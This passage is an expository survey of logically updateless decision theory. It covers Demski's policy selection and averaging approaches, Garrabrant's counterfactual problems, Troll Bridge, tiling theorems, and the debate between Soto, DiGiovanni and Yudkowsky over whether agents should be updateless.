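| base-10 logarithm of n | 12 | 1,728 | 1 followed by a million zeros |

Computing the $n$-th digit takes somewhat more than $n$ steps, so with the square root, the trader has ample time. With the fourth root it doesn't, but a trader allowed $m^5$ steps would have $10^{15}$. A standard inductor has traders for every polynomial limit, so any fixed root of $n$ eventually lets the early market learn the digits, and the agent stops paying. The logarithm grows slowly enough to prevent this, if the digits really are unpredictable to faster methods. (Demski assumes traders with exponential time, to simplify the argument. They could compute the $n$-th digit by about day $\log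 n$, so $f$ would have to grow more slowly still.)

With a slow $f$, the agent goes on using poor beliefs for much longer. If $f$ is the logarithm, the agent chooses its policy for the trillionth digit on day 12, when the market has at most twelve traders. Demski considers this trade-off real, because an agent that is willing to pay over easier digits must take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing $f$.

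In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier state, from day $f(f(n))$, to decide how to use the state from day $f(n)$. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on this problem, replied that extra stages give some protection but leave the first choice to an even less informed state. If $f$ is the logarithm, the state from day 1 would make that choice for the trillionth digit. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. He worried that an agent could give up control to beings that don't exist if it disregards too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it disregards too little.

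Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can't reconsider that choice after further thought. A clever policy might examine alternatives and imitate a better one, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers no guarantee that the early state will choose such a policy.

### Averaging over a sequence of problems

Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* does not use early belief states. The agent evaluates each strategy by how much it would have earned on average over all the problems so far. If Omega plays with consecutive digits of π and half of them are odd, always paying earns an average of $45 per round. This average hardly changes when the agent learns that the current digit is even, so the agent pays.

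The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small margin $\varepsilon$. Before each decision, it calculates every strategy's average. It keeps its current strategy unless another has an average more than $\varepsilon$ higher, in which case it switches to the one with the highest average.

Demski proves that the agent's own average converges to within $\varepsilon$ of the best strategy's, or better, if each strategy's average converges and early mistakes don't affect the long-run average. Once the averages have nearly settled, the gaps between them change too little to make the agent switch again. From then on it follows a single strategy, and since early mistakes don't affect its long-run average, that average is the same as if it had followed the strategy from the start. If an early decision has permanent effects, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent ignores those effects when it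 chooses.

The answer also depends on which sequence the agent considers. Paying averages $45 over all the digits of π, but −$10 over the even digits alone. An even digit belongs to both sequences, and the agent's situation is the same whichever one it uses. Demski compares the sequence to a prior, since it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggests preferring the broader sequence without a reason to do otherwise, but doubts that anyone will find a universal one.

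### The value of an action never taken

To calculate these averages, the agent has to know what it would have earned with strategies it never used. Demski assumes that some system of logical counterfactuals provides the right answers. This assumes away the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles, which affects even a choice between $5 and $10.

Suppose an agent chooses each day between $5, which gives it utility 0.5, and $10, which gives it utility 1. It uses its logical inductor to estimate its expected utility given each choice, and takes the $5 only if the estimate for the $5 is higher. Garrabrant shows that this agent may take the $5 every time, even though it seems that it should learn to take the $10.

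The reason is that traders can make conditional bets, which are refunded if the condition turns out to be false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold the expected utility of taking the $5 near 0.5, which is correct, and that of taking the $10 near 0, which is far too low. The agent therefore takes the $5. Every bet conditional on taking the $10 is refunded, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Other traders may know the correct value, but they have too little money to move the price.

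The same thing could happen with averages. If an agent has always refused to pay Omega, a wealthy trader could push the market's estimate of what always paying would have earned to −$10 per round. The agent would never pay, so the trader would never lose money on this estimate.

An agent can force such bets to pay out by exploring, which means taking each action occasionally even when it looks bad. Besides the risk that a bad action is disastrous, Garrabrant points out that exploring may not show what would happen if the agent took the action deliberately. Let $A$ be 5 or 10, and let the utility be

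$$U = \frac{A + 100\,P_n(A = 5)}{1000}.$$

The agent now gets a large bonus if its inductor expects it to choose 5. When the inductor assigns 5 a probability near 1, choosing 5 earns 0.105. If the agent explores by choosing 10, it still gets the bonus, because the inductor expected 5, and it earns 0.110. The agent learns that 10 is better and switches. The inductor then comes to expect 10, so the agent loses the bonus and earns only 0.010.

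Policy selection relies on exploration too, since the agent picks a policy at random at times that the market on day $f(n)$ can't predict. This solves the $5 and $10 problem, but probably not another that Demski describes, called Troll Bridge. There, staying on one side of a bridge is worth 5 and crossing is worth 10, but if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

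Let $S$ be the statement "if I cross, I get 0". Suppose the early market has a proof of $S$. It then values crossing at 0, so the agent crosses only when exploring, and when it does, it gets 0. Thus if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. The market therefore eventually finds a proof of $S$, and the agent stops crossing except to explore. Those occasional crossings seem to confirm that it was right to stop. A slower $f$ only delays the point at which it stops.

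Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested examining what happens when a trader with 90% of the money wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to a dollar as soon as a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad would ruin that trader. He agreed that the argument needed more careful checking.

### When an agent would keep its decision rule

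An agent that uses early beliefs may still lack reflective stability, which Demski and colleagues call *tiling*. Their simple result for UDT1.1 involves little trust, because a single calculation fixes every action in advance. They also wanted a theorem in which the agent trusts later decisions that it can't yet predict.

They prove that UDT1.0 never strictly prefers an action that rewrites its policy, given five assumptions:

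1. Each rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't set off further rewrites.
2. A rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it while already having a policy that gives the new response.
3. The agent is certain that it will choose its other response by the UDT1.0 rule.
4. It is certain that this rule will select the same response as planning both responses together.
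5. It expects that leaving the other response to such joint planning will achieve at least the value of the best pair of responses.

The second assumption implies that a rewrite can't be worth more than the best pair of responses. The fifth implies that the agent can get at least that much by leaving the other response to joint planning. The third and fourth ensure that the agent's ordinary decision rule already chooses that response. The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing it.

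The fifth assumption is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations. Like the simpler results, the theorem uses a single fixed prior, so it doesn't cover a logical inductor. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that a similar theorem would hold for an inductor whose early beliefs met extra conditions.

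One such condition comes from unpublished work by Eisenstat, which they describe in an appendix. It treats the inductor's whole list of prices on a later day as an observation. An early state normally has no price for a sentence describing that list, because the sentence is far too long. Eisenstat assigns these sentences probabilities that must satisfy

$$P_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_Q P_{n-1}(\text{tomorrow's price list is } Q)\; Q(\phi).$$

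Suppose "the trillionth digit of π is odd" costs 30 cents today, and its price on tomorrow's list will be either 90 or 10 cents. The list with the 90-cent price must then have probability 1/4 and the list with the 10-cent price 3/4, since $\frac14 \cdot 0.90 + \frac34 \cdot 0.10 = 0.30$. The change in price becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on seeing the new list, and an updateless agent can choose a policy that responds to each possible list.

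However, the equation also holds if the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and so gives any change probability zero. The construction therefore needs further conditions to make the agent's beliefs about long sentences sensible. Demski and colleagues hope one will be that an agent confident in a general law is also confident in its instances, however long.

They also want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever this is advantageous. In their example, Omega tosses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely at the start. If the agent first sees ten demonstration tosses that all land heads, the chance that the next toss lands tails, the rewarding side, is 1/12. This is just below the 1/11 at which paying breaks even, so the agent should refuse to pay if Omega considers only what it would do after seeing those ten heads.

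Omega might instead pay the reward with a probability equal to the agent's average probability of paying over all the demonstrations it could have seen. Paying after ten heads then makes the reward more likely even in cases where the agent would have seen something else. If $h$ is the probability of heads after a given demonstration, paying there adds $50 - 10h$ dollars to the policy's value, weighted by the demonstration's probability. The unweighted amount is at least $40, so the agent should always pay. It should ignore the evidence only when its response to that evidence affects other cases. Appel's influence measures are meant to detect such effects. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this behaviour to mathematical beliefs.

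### Whether agents should aim to be updateless

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that the difficulty of choosing an early day is fundamental. Letting its actions depend on more information can help an agent respond better to its situation, but can also keep it from honoring commitments that benefit it in other situations. Which facts it should use depends on its prior, so no rule is best for every prior.

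Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, which keeps its earlier and later decisions consistent. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide how later actions should depend on what the agent learns. It may decide badly because it doesn't have that information yet.

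The danger is greatest when several agents try to commit before learning about each other. Suppose two agents can each be aggressive or yield. Being aggressive gains 10 if the other yields and loses 100 if it doesn't, while yielding is worth 0. An agent that is 95% sure the other will yield values a commitment to aggression at $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$. If both agents start with this belief and commit, each loses 100. An agent could avoid this loss by waiting to see what the other does, but an opponent who expected it to wait could win by committing first.

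One commenter thought that updateless agents would avoid such races by offering to cooperate and by sometimes accepting a collision to discourage bullies. Soto replied that whether this works depends on what the other agents believe. He accepts that, in practice, agents with reasonable priors might find that most thinking is safe, even though no method works for all priors.

The appeal to consistency is also open to dispute. In the usual philosophical sense, an agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out its own plans. As a commenter on Soto's post noted, an agent can do this by predicting that it will refuse Omega and planning accordingly. But such an agent still isn't reflectively stable.

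DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, denies that rationality requires even consistency over time. He treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers who happen to share values. The earlier self may bind the later one if it can, but merely intending to pay doesn't oblige the later self to pay. Joe Carlsmith had asked, about a similar case, why someone who would go to great expense to bind themselves to act a certain way shouldn't just act that way without the expense. DiGiovanni answers that a mother who shared all your goals still wouldn't burn money on demand just because you would once have wanted her to.

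DiGiovanni accepts that people may benefit from convincing themselves to be updateless, but sees less reason for it in mathematics, where there may never have been an earlier self who was ignorant of the relevant fact and wanted to make the commitment. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) considers updatelessness the best way for an agent to coordinate its own decisions across times and possibilities, but says that it doesn't establish cooperation between agents that haven't already considered each other.

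Another participant in the debate over Soto's post proposed that an agent stay updateless about observations but update fully on computations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it wouldn't need early beliefs about distant digits. It would pay Omega when the mugging depended on a coin flip but refuse when it depended on a digit the agent had computed, unless it had bound itself beforehand. The proposer accepted this loss because counterlogical muggings seem rare. Soto replied that negotiations between agents could create equivalent situations, and that there is no sharp boundary between learning from observation and learning from computation.

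A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* tentatively suggested that if Omega keeps repeating its offer, the agent could stop accepting on the day it would have learned the digit had Omega never appeared.
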